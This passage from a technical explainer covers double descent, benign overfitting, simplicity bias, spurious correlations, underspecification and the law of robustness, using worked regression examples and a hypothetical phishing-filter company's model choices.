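A linear regression with two training examples shows the mechanism. Suppose the true answer is the input *a*, but the model may also use two irrelevant inputs, *b* and *c*. The first example has *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1, and the second has *a* = 1, *b* = 1.1 and *c* = −1. Both true answers are 1, but noise has changed the labels to 1.1 and 0.9. The last column gives each model's prediction for a new case with *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0, where the true answer is also 1.

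| Inputs used | Coefficients | Sum of squared coefficients | Prediction (truth: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *a*, *b* | 3.1, −2 | 13.6 | 2.1 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0.48, 0.50, 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

With two inputs, only one pair of coefficients fits both labels. The examples differ by only 0.1 in *b*, so *b* needs a coefficient of −2 to produce the difference of −0.2 in the labels, and *a* needs 3.1 to compensate. With three inputs, infinitely many settings fit exactly. The table shows the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. It fits the noise mainly through *c*, which differs by 2 between the examples and so needs only a small coefficient.

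In *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, McKelvey (2023) explains the peak using the smallest singular value of the table of inputs. An exact fit can magnify an error in the labels by at most one divided by this value in its coefficients. In the example, this maximum is about 20 with two inputs and 0.7 with three.

The same thing happens on average with random data. Suppose there are *n* training examples and *p* independent inputs, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the labels contain noise of variance *σ*². The noise then adds this much to the expected squared error on new cases:

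*σ*²*p*/(*n* − *p* − 1) if *p* is below *n* − 1

*σ*²*n*/(*p* − *n* − 1) if *p* is above *n* + 1

For 20 training examples, this gives:

| Inputs | 5 | 10 | 18 | 19 to 21 | 22 | 40 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error added by noise, in units of *σ*² | 0.36 | 1.1 | 18 | infinite | 20 | 1.05 | 0.11 |

These figures cover only variance. The minimum-norm solution also shrinks real effects, keeping on average only a fraction *n*/*p* of each true coefficient, or 10% with 200 inputs. So the largest model in this example isn't necessarily the best. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise attributes double descent largely to variance and warns that it doesn't make larger models better in every case. Whether error falls lower in the second descent than in the first depends on whether the small-norm solution suits the task.

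### The experiments of 2018 and 2019

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues made double descent widely known, although Wilson traces the pattern back to at least 1989. One of their models was a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer, which amounts to linear regression on random features. They trained it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could not classify new digits. With more features, the error fell below its lowest value before the peak.

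Their explanation is that a larger family of models contains more models that fit the data exactly, and some of these are smoother than any exact fit in a smaller family. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, models with 40 and 4,000 features both fitted every point. A scaled measure of the size of the coefficients was about 695 for the smaller model and 159 for the larger one, whose curve also looked smoother.

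A neural network reaches the threshold when it has roughly as many parameters as the number of training examples multiplied by the number of outputs. For 4,000 digits in ten classes, that is 40,000 parameters, which is where Belkin and colleagues found the peak. The phishing task has one output and 18,000 training emails per fold, so its threshold is about 18,000 parameters, and C, with 7 million, is far beyond it. Duplicate examples and redundant inputs can move the threshold, as *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) points out.

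Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the pattern in modern image and translation networks. In one experiment, they gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels and trained networks of many widths. They also measured complexity by "effective model complexity" instead of the parameter count. This is the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit with almost no error. When it is close to the number of training examples, making the model more complex can raise test error.

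This definition also covers training time and data. Longer training lets a network fit more examples, so the test error of a large network can fall, rise and fall again during one training run. More data moves the threshold towards larger models, which can make a given model worse. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same effect in a simpler setting. With 40 inputs, the formula above gives an added error of 1.05*σ*² for 20 examples and 38*σ*² for 38 examples.

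The peak is strongest when the labels are noisy. Without added label noise, Nakkiran and colleagues saw only a plateau on CIFAR-10, though they still saw a peak on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) offers an explanation. As networks grow, bias falls steadily while variance rises and then falls, so the total error peaks only if variance rises enough. In most of the paper's experiments, the rise was too small and the error fell steadily with size.

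According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), researchers can describe the peak rigorously in linear regression and related models, but they do not yet have a full account for deep networks.

### Benign overfitting

Benign overfitting means that a model fits the noise in its training data exactly and still predicts well on new data. In the regression with 200 inputs, the model reproduces all the noise in its 20 training labels, but that noise adds only 0.11*σ*² to the error on new cases. Each training example has its own combination of 200 values, and a new case rarely resembles it closely, so the adjustment that fits one noisy label has little effect on predictions for new cases.

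This also happens outside neural networks. Wilson's penalised polynomial recovers a straight line when the data lie on one, but at degree 150 it can also fit pure noise perfectly. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)* (2019) gives a similar example with degree 1,000 and concludes that barely overfitting is worse than going "all in".

Even "benign" overfitting can still make a model perform worse. In an experiment that Wilson describes, a model fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly as more and more of the labels were altered. Its performance on new images stayed reasonable but got steadily worse. The phishing company would therefore still gain from correcting wrong labels, even if D can fit them and still perform reasonably. Good average performance is also little evidence that a model will withstand an attacker who searches for weak spots near the memorised examples.

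### Counting the parameters a model uses

Curth and colleagues accept that the error falls twice as parameters are added, but they dispute that complexity keeps growing. They repeated the experiments by Belkin and colleagues on decision trees, boosting and regression with random features. In each case, the second descent began exactly where the experiment switched to a different way of adding parameters.

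The change is easiest to see with trees. Belkin and colleagues first gave a single tree more leaves. Once it couldn't grow any further, they added parameters by averaging more and more fully grown trees. Averaging reduces variance, so the error fell. When Curth and colleagues made the switch to averaging earlier, they could move or remove the peak in error. In the boosting experiment, the switch was from adding boosting rounds to averaging separate boosted models.

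In the regression, the switch between the two ways of adding parameters is hard to see. Once there are more features than training examples (*n*), the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to ordinary regression on *n* combinations of the features. Further features improve these combinations, but the number of fitted dimensions stays at *n*. Curth and colleagues could produce several peaks in test error by alternating between the two ways of adding parameters.

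To put all these models on one scale, they used a version of the effective number of parameters that works for new inputs. A prediction at input *x* is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights *s*₁(*x*) to *sₙ*(*x*). For a set of inputs, the measure is

effective number = *n* × average of [*s*₁(*x*)² + … + *sₙ*(*x*)²]

For a model that fits exactly, the effective number is always *n* on the training inputs, but it can be very different on new ones. The cubic from the first section has an effective number of 4 on its four training inputs, about 2.6 at *x* = 1.5 and 2,964 at *x* = 5. For the regression with 20 random examples, the effective number on new examples is about 7 when the model has five inputs, 400 when it has 22 and only 2 when it has 200.

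When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this number for unseen inputs, the U-shape returned in all three experiments. The models beyond the threshold had more parameters but used fewer of them on new inputs. This convincingly explains the results for these three methods. Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks, so whether the same measure would restore the U-shape for those models is still an open question.

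Wilson prefers another measure, effective dimensionality, which has been applied to deep networks. For a positive constant *α*, it is the sum of *λ*/(*λ* + *α*) over the eigenvalues *λ* of a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in different directions. It roughly counts the directions in which the data determine the parameters. Wilson reports that it rises up to the threshold and then falls, both in an image network and in a linear model. Curth and colleagues object that it doesn't fall beyond the threshold in linear regression. The small example above supports them, since with *α* = 1 the measure rises from 0.81 with two inputs to 1.47 with three. A team that reports an effective number of parameters should therefore say which measure it used and on which inputs.

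### Neural networks prefer simple functions

The minimum-norm rule explains why a large linear model can produce a smooth fit. Deep networks have no such explicit rule, yet they also tend to learn simple functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied this with networks that take seven yes/no inputs, which allow 128 combinations. They trained the networks on 64 combinations and tested them on the other 64. All 2⁶⁴ ways to label the test combinations are consistent with the training data, so a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance.

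A network with random parameters is more likely to express a particular simple function than a particular complex one. If a function's complexity *K* is roughly the length of its compressed description, the chance that the network expresses that function falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows as 2ᴷ, so the two effects cancel, and all the functions at one level of complexity are together about as likely as all those at another. If the chance fell only as 2⁻ᴷᐟ², functions with a complexity of 50 would together be about a million times as likely as those with a complexity of 10.

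Mingard and colleagues then weakened the preference for simple functions by starting one type of network with larger random parameters. The networks still fitted all the training data, but they did much worse on new data when the true function was simple. When it was very complex, both versions did badly. Tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern. Because the architecture and parameter count stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the preference affects generalisation.

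The result explains why large networks can generalise at all, but not why a larger one often does better than a smaller one. Mingard and colleagues say that network size did not matter much to the question they studied. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks prefer simple solutions more strongly and can even be compressed to smaller files after training, but calls the reason an open question. A preference for simplicity can also cause errors if the simplest pattern is accidental, such as a missing email footer.

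### What this means for the search

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that double descent rarely matters in practice. They suggest that regularisation and early stopping may be why it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. In the two-input example, a little regularisation improves the prediction almost exactly as much as adding the third input did. If training adds a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squared coefficients to the squared error, the coefficients shrink from 3.1 and −2 to 0.52 and 0.43, and the prediction improves from 2.1 to 0.74.

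They are probably right about most well-tuned models, but Nakkiran and colleagues still found a peak on CIFAR-100, without added label noise, even when they stopped training at the best moment. A team also can't assume its regularisation is strong enough just because it has some.

When the company varies the size of a neural network, it should therefore not stop at the first rise in validation error. Suppose a version of C with 5,000 parameters has a validation error of 3.1% and one with 20,000 has 3.4%. If the company stopped there, it might conclude that this type of network can't meet the 3% ceiling, although the version with 7 million parameters reaches 2.4%. It is worth trying a few much larger sizes, and stronger regularisation at the size where the error rose. If a small version already meets all the requirements, the company can keep it, even if versions beyond the peak have a lower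 error.

For the boosted trees, however, the company has little reason to expect 30,000 trees to undo the rise it saw at 3,000, because Curth and colleagues found no second descent from adding boosting rounds alone. Averaging several separately trained versions of B is more promising. It multiplies the parameter count but usually makes the predictions more stable, so the higher count alone is not a good reason to reject the averaged model as too complex.

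## Complexity and failure under changed conditions

The cubic in the first section was brittle because it was too flexible. A model can also be brittle because the pattern it learned is too simple. A phishing filter that treats a missing company footer as a sign of phishing could have either problem. It may have had enough capacity to memorise the few emails that break the footer rule, or it may have learned the rule because it was the easiest pattern to learn. The two problems have different remedies, so it helps to find out which one the filter has.

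### Spurious correlations and memorised exceptions

A spurious correlation links a feature to the label in the training data without a causal connection, so it can disappear when conditions change. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, used two image datasets to study how model size affects performance on cases where such a link fails. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and nearly all the blond people are women. Blond men make up 1% of the training set (*FairDropout*, 2025). In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water.

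Sagawa and colleagues split each dataset into four groups, such as blond men and blond women, and measured the worst-group error, the error rate in the group where the model does worst. They used reweighting to protect the small groups, giving each group the same total weight in training.

| Dataset and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
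| CelebA, overparameterised networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, overparameterised models | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average error fell as the models grew in both cases, so a team choosing by average error alone would have picked the models that failed most often on blond men.

Larger models can do worse on the worst group because they tend to fit the data in whatever way requires the least memorising. In one simulation, 300 of the 3,000 training examples were exceptions to the spurious correlation, so a model that used the spurious feature had to memorise only those 300. The genuine feature was so noisy that even the best rule based on it got about 16% of examples wrong, so a model that used it would have had to memorise about 480. Small models can't memorise the exceptions, and reweighting increases the penalty for getting those examples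 wrong, so small models have to use the genuine feature. When half the examples were exceptions, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group.

This suggests changing the data. Sagawa and colleagues removed examples from the larger groups until all four groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on the full set. The two networks had about the same average error.

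The result depends on reweighting, which requires someone to label the groups, so it is not the general warning against large models it is often taken to be. Without reweighting, the worst-group error was high at every size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested ordinary training on a wider range of image and language models and found that larger models did no worse on the worst group, and larger pre-trained models often did better. On Waterbirds, going from an 18-layer to a 152-layer pre-trained network cut the worst-group error by about 18%. This study is closer to the phishing company's situation, because the company hasn't labelled any groups and its models D and E are pre-trained.

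Later work confirms that networks memorise the exceptions to a spurious correlation. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this memorisation to a small portion of a network's neurons. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), networks often classified the exceptions perfectly in training but did consistently badly on new ones. Researchers agree much less that a smaller model would avoid the problem. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) lists conflicting theoretical results on whether overparameterisation helps or hurts under distribution shift.

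### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias, the tendency to learn simple functions, helps large networks generalise, but it is harmful when the simplest pattern does not hold under changed conditions.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they knew which feature was simplest. One consisted of images with a handwritten digit above a photograph, where a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. But four standard image networks trained on the combined images reached 100% using only the digits. Shuffling the digits between images reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs did not affect it.

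The bias can even reduce accuracy on familiar data. In another experiment, a simple feature gave the right answer 95% of the time, and several complex features gave it every time. Networks of six sizes all relied on the simple feature and scored about 95%. They scored 100% when the researchers removed the simple feature, so they had enough capacity to learn the better rule. Neither adversarial training nor averaging several networks solved the problem. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) describes a more successful approach. Researchers trained a collection of models and kept one that had found patterns ordinary training misses.

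These datasets are artificial, and real features are rarely so easy to separate. Still, the reproducibility study also found that models relied almost exclusively on a spurious feature when it was very simple, such as the brightness of the background. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) shows that the bias can harm groups that are harder for the model to learn, even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut. Adding layers may not help, since *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites experiments in which deeper networks had a stronger bias towards shortcuts.

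Regularisation, a common remedy for overfitting, can increase a model's reliance on an input that is merely correlated with the one that determines the label. Suppose a digit's shape and colour each take the value 1 or −1 and agree 90% of the time, and the label equals the shape. With plenty of data, linear regression without a penalty gives the shape a weight of 1 and the colour a weight of 0. With a squared penalty of strength 1, the weights become 0.40 and 0.24, because spreading weight across two correlated inputs reduces the sum of the squared weights.

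In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, including enough data, the penalty that gives the lowest error on familiar data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. They also proved that a heavily overparameterised model with random features behaves like a penalised linear model, even without an added penalty. Excess parameters can therefore lead a model to learn spurious correlations by biasing it towards simple solutions. However, Sagawa and colleagues found that stronger regularisation reduced the worst-group error of large models trained with reweighting, so a team has to test which effect is stronger in its own case.

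### How the amount of data changes what a model learns

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict when a network will rely on a shortcut. They assume that training picks the model with the shortest total description. The bits that describe the model are a fixed cost, while the bits that correct its errors grow with the number of training examples. Suppose the phishing company could choose between three rules:

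| Rule | Bits to describe it | Bits per email to correct its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Footer only | 100 | 0.30 |
| Content of the message | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| Content plus the writing habits of each office | 20,000 | 0.15 |

With fewer than 9,000 emails, the footer rule gives the shortest total description. From 9,000 to 380,000, the content rule does, and it is also the rule most likely to work at a new office. With more than 380,000, the rule that gives the shortest description includes the habits of particular offices, which could mislead the filter elsewhere. More data of the same kind can therefore stop the filter from relying on the footer, but later make it rely on office habits.

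Marty and colleagues tested this on images of digits with a colour and a watermark that were both linked to the label. The colour was a simple shortcut, while using the watermarks meant memorising many patterns. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features closely matched the predictions, with a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually and the theory treats features as separate, so nobody could calculate these thresholds for real emails with much confidence.

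### Tuning the preference for simplicity

Simplicity bias may both help and harm a model. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) tested the effect of adjusting it in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text. They fine-tuned three versions of CLIP's image network, two ResNets and a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10.

In the ResNets, they replaced the activation function, which has a sharp corner, with a smoother one. A setting *β* controls the smoothness, with 1 for the original function and lower values for smoother ones. To check that this strengthened the simplicity bias, they compared how strongly the output reacts to gradual changes across an image and to fine detail. A higher ratio means a stronger preference for simple patterns. The results for the smaller ResNet were:

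| *β* | Simplicity ratio | CIFAR-10 | New images (CIFAR-10.1) | Corrupted images | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 96.0% | 90.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 96.2% | 90.9% | 79.5% | 40.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 96.4% | 91.4% | 81.3% | 28.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 26.6% |

PGD is projected gradient descent, the attack described in the first section. As the preference for simplicity grew, accuracy on newly collected images rose by 2.1 points, while accuracy under attack fell by 14.6 points. Accuracy on images with noise, blur, fog and similar damage was highest when the preference was moderate.

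Chang and colleagues found a similar conflict in the vision transformer, whose simplicity they varied by rescaling the weights in its normalisation layers. The simplest setting did best on average on the original and new CIFAR images, but the most complex one raised accuracy from 21.7% to 32.5% under PGD, an attack that follows the model's gradients. Three other gradient-based attacks also generally worked less well on more complex models. The success of an attack that rearranges pixels without using gradients did not vary consistently with complexity.

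The effect on new images is less certain. CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 images, so 2.1 points is about 42 images, and the study reports no margins of error for its accuracies. The effect on attacks is much larger, but part of it may come from the attack itself, since a smoother network gives PGD more reliable gradients.

Shah and colleagues blamed simplicity bias for failures under distribution shift, but here it seemed to help. The two results are compatible because the shifts were different. In the digit-and-photograph data, the researchers broke the link between the simplest feature and the label. The new CIFAR images were collected in a similar way to the originals, so simple patterns mostly still predicted the labels. The best amount of simplicity also varied between tasks. For photographs of wild animals, the ResNets did best on average at *β* = 0.9, and the transformer did best when it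 was slightly more complex than the original.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

A machine-learning pipeline is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard epidemic model that has only two parameters. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate *b* − 1/*D*, where *b* is the number of people one infected person infects per day and *D* is the number of days that person stays infectious.

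For example, *b* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and *b* = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so early case counts can't distinguish between them. But the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at once at the peak in the first case, and about 5% in the second. Even a very small model can therefore have more parameters than the data can determine.

One experiment in the study used 50 copies of an image network, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on damaged ones. A larger network, pre-trained on far more images, was much more accurate on both kinds of image, but its copies still varied by 1.9 points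 on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

Linear models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic data, each using different variants to represent groups of nearly identical ones. The models did about equally well on British test data, but their performance on people from other backgrounds varied far more, and a model's score on the British data was only weakly correlated with its score on the other group (0.135). Similar scores on familiar data are therefore little reason to assume that two models will behave alike elsewhere, even if both are simple.

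### Tests that expose brittleness

Four tests can reveal these failures. A team should run them on smaller and larger versions of the same model, as with a validation curve.

| Test | Result that points to excess complexity | Result that points to a model too simple or data too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out sites or periods | Larger versions lose more accuracy and end up worse than smaller ones | Smaller versions end up worse (too simple), or all sizes fail about equally (data too narrow) |
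| Worst-group error | Almost no training errors in the group but many on new cases, and a smaller version does better | Many errors in the group even in training (too simple), or all sizes fail on new cases (data too narrow) |
| Corrupted inputs | A smaller or more regularised version copes better | A larger version copes better (too simple), or damage to one easy feature ruins every size (data too narrow) |
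| Retrained copies | Copies diverge on changed inputs, and those of a smaller version diverge less | Copies all make the same mistakes, or diverge equally at every size |

**Held-out sites or periods.** Besides testing on later emails, the phishing company can train on all its offices but one, test on the one it left out, and repeat this for each office. Suppose B's error rises from 2.7% to 3.5% at a new office and D's from 2.2% to 4.5%. D's extra complexity is then a likely cause of its larger rise, and the company should try a smaller or more strongly regularised version of D. If D's error rose only to 3.2%, the rise would still be larger than B's, but D would be the better filter. If both errors rose to about 5%, the company would probably need emails from more offices.

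This test samples only three offices, which limits what it can show, however many emails each office sends. D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar test on ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' scores varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data, but there were only 287 of those images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set.

**Worst-group error.** Suppose only 100 of the company's 10,000 legitimate emails lack the footer, and D wrongly blocks 40 of them when they are held out of training. That is a 40% failure rate for the group, but it adds only 0.2 percentage points to D's overall error. If D classifies all 100 correctly when it is trained on them, it probably memorised them. That doesn't prove D is too large, because Pham and colleagues found that smaller models often fail on such groups too. The company should compare D with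 a smaller version, and with a version of the same size retrained on equal numbers of legitimate emails with and without the footer. If balancing the data solves the problem, the company can keep D at its current size.

This test works only for groups that someone has thought of. With 100 emails, the 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

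The company can test the filter on corrupted inputs by adding typing errors, removing formatting or deleting footers, and increasing the damage in steps. It can also borrow the shuffling test from Shah and colleagues by swapping footers between emails and, separately, swapping the message text. If swapping footers makes the filter much less accurate and swapping text barely changes its accuracy, the filter has learned to use the footer as a shortcut, even if it has billions of parameters. Making the filter smaller is unlikely to help, and training it on emails in which the footer no longer predicts the label is more promising.

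The damage has to resemble what will occur when the filter is in use. Of the four settings in Chang and colleagues' experiment, the one that did best on newly collected images did worst on corrupted ones, so success on one kind of change is weak evidence of success on another.

The company can repeat its comparison of copies trained with different random seeds, this time on changed emails, to see whether the copies disagree more often. In the ImageNet experiment, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of images from ObjectNet, a collection of objects in unusual settings. A fairer comparison uses only ordinary images of the same types of object, on which the copies disagreed 25% of the time. Some of the remaining increase is unsurprising, because the copies got about three quarters of the ObjectNet images wrong, and two copies that are both wrong can still give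 different answers.

Retrained copies of a model can also share the same mistake. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the surgical ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Retrained copies would probably rely on the marks too, and only tests on images without them would reveal the problem.

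## What theory says about model size and adversarial vulnerability

In the fine-tuned CLIP networks, a stronger preference for simple patterns was associated with lower accuracy under attack. Theory gives a separate reason to doubt that simpler models are safer. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting it. If a small model fits such data closely, its output must therefore change sharply in response to small changes in some inputs, which are the inputs attackers look for. This theorem, the law of robustness, is the strongest theoretical argument against the claim that excess complexity makes models easy to attack. But a large model isn't automatically safe, because other theorems show that fitting noise can create vulnerabilities in models of any size.

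### The law of robustness

Suppose a model with *p* parameters trains on *n* examples, each described by *d* numbers. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise of variance *σ*². Even the true relation would have a mean squared error of about *σ*² on these examples, so a model with a lower error has fitted some of the noise. If the model's error is lower by at least *ε*, then with high probability

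Lipschitz constant ≥ (*ε*/*σ*) × √(*nd*/*p*)

apart from constants and logarithms. The table leaves out those factors and *ε*/*σ*, and uses 60,000 examples with 50 dimensions. If a model's Lipschitz constant is *L*, an attacker has to move an input by at least 1/*L* to change the output by 1, so a lower limit on *L* is an upper limit on this guaranteed distance.

| Parameters | Lipschitz constant is at least | Guaranteed distance is at most |
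|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
| 200,000 | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 750,000 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 million | 1 | 1 |

About 60,000 parameters are enough to fit 60,000 labels, but a fit with a Lipschitz constant of 1 needs *d* times as many, where *d* is the input dimension. Quadrupling the parameters halves the lowest Lipschitz constant a fit can have.

These figures show how the limit scales and don't predict the slope of a real model. One version of the proof has explicit constants, which make the guaranteed slope at least 100 times smaller for normally distributed inputs. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out a smooth fit with 60,000 parameters.

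The law rests on three main assumptions. The first is that the labels contain noise. Without noise, a small model could fit the data perfectly and smoothly, as a straight line does when the points lie on one.

The second condition is that small changes to the parameters change the output only slightly, and that no parameter is astronomically large. Otherwise a single parameter with enough digits could index a list of all smooth functions, and the parameter count would not limit which functions the model could represent. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network that avoids the law's limit in this way.

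The third is isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function has almost the same value on nearly all inputs. In symbols, for any function *f* with Lipschitz constant *L*,

chance that *f*(*x*) is at least *t* from its average ≤ 2 exp(−*dt*²/(2*cL*²))

where *c* depends on how the inputs are distributed. It is 1 for normally distributed inputs scaled to a typical length of 1. With 50 dimensions and *L* = 1, the chance that the output is 1 or more away from its average is at most about 3 in 100 billion. With *L* = 7, the formula gives a limit above 1, so it no longer restricts the function at all.

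Isoperimetry also holds for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, and the law covers mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, such as one cluster for each class. Nobody has established that isoperimetry holds for photographs or emails.

### Why smooth functions rarely fit noise

The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips, 1 or −1, and the model has to fit all of them. Leaving out constants, it has four steps:

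1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant *L*, chosen before anyone sees the data. Its average output can't be close to both 1 and −1, so at least one of the labels is 1 or more away from the average. By isoperimetry, the function outputs that label with a probability of at most about exp(−*d*/*L*²).
2. About half of the *n* examples have that label, and the function has to get every one of them right. The chance of this is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²).
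3. If there are *N* functions to choose from, the chance that at least one fits is at most *N* × exp(−*nd*/*L*²). This is tiny unless ln *N* is at least about *nd*/*L*².
4. A model with adjustable parameters can express infinitely many functions, but nearly equal settings give nearly equal functions, so it is enough to count settings on a fine grid. With 1,000 settings for each parameter, *N* is 1,000ᵖ and ln *N* is about 6.9*p*. So *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*², which means that *L* must be at least about √(*nd*/*p*).

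The argument for Occam's razor used the same kind of counting, but here a lucky fit to noise requires either many functions or steep ones. When the data contain a real pattern as well as noise, Bubeck and Sellke show that a model whose error is below the noise level must correlate with the noise, then apply the same argument to that correlation.

In high dimensions, a model with about *nd* parameters can fit *n* training examples smoothly, where *d* is the number of coordinates in each input. One such model places a smooth bump at each training input, with a height equal to its label. Random inputs are so far apart in high dimensions that the bumps don't overlap, so the model fits every label without being steep. It has *n*(*d* + 1) parameters because it stores *d* coordinates and one label for each example. But it outputs zero away from the training inputs, so it is useless for new cases.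 A smooth fit to the training data therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on new inputs, whether or not an attacker has altered them.

The Lipschitz constant also measures only a function's steepest point. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. Under their law, a small model must be steep somewhere, but typical inputs may or may not be near a steep point.

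### Handwritten digits and distillation

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. In those experiments, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million.

Each image has 784 pixels, but digits vary in far fewer ways. Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, so under the law a model needs roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. This is much closer to the experimental results than the tens of thousands given by the classical rule of one parameter per example.

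They call the comparison highly speculative, and it is weak evidence. The assumed dimensions differ by a factor of ten, so the prediction was unlikely to be far off. The experiments also measured robust accuracy on new images under attacks that limit the change to each pixel, while the law is about training error and the total distance an image is moved.

By the same reasoning, a robust ImageNet model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained for robustness at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because the networks were too small.

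Distilling a huge model into a small one does little to get around the law, because the theorem also covers small models with only *s* nonzero parameters in a network with room for *p*. For these models, the limit depends on *s* multiplied by a logarithm that includes *p*, instead of on *p* itself. The natural logarithm of 12 billion is about 23, so starting from a model the size of the phishing company's E would relax the limit only slightly. The original model would have to be exponentially large to escape the limit.

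Bubeck and Sellke's formula for deep networks multiplies *p* by the number of layers under the square root, which seems to favour depth over width. They warn against relying on this, because the effect of depth almost disappears if training keeps each layer from stretching its input too much. The choice of smoothness measure also matters, since earlier work they cite on two-layer networks used the Barron norm and found no conflict between smoothness and a small network.

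### The average distance to a wrong answer

The original law doesn't apply well to classifiers. A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The score that determines the label usually has one, but doubling every score doubles the constant without changing any labels.

Von Berg and colleagues therefore use class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted label. They proved that if a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest error on new data that any model of its type could reach, its class stability is at most of order

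√(*p*/(*nd*))

or a second term that becomes small when *d* is large. For 60,000 examples and 50 dimensions, the first term is 0.14 with 60,000 parameters and 1 with 3 million. Since class stability is an average, this result goes further than the original law. A small classifier that fits noise has many inputs close to a decision boundary, not just a steep place somewhere.

The proof requires a finite list of classifiers. Any network stored with 32 bits per parameter belongs to such a list, but ln *N* is then about 22*p*, which makes the limit looser. For parameters that vary continuously, von Berg and colleagues prove a limit on a different quantity, the average confidence of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. The true distance to the boundary can be larger than this ratio, so a low ratio doesn't prove that a classifier is easy to attack.

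A large enough model may not be stable even if someone trains it well. In 2023, Bombari and colleagues proved that size is sufficient for smooth regression with one kind of very wide network, but not with a random-features model. The type of model therefore matters as well as its number of parameters.

### Data that crowd together

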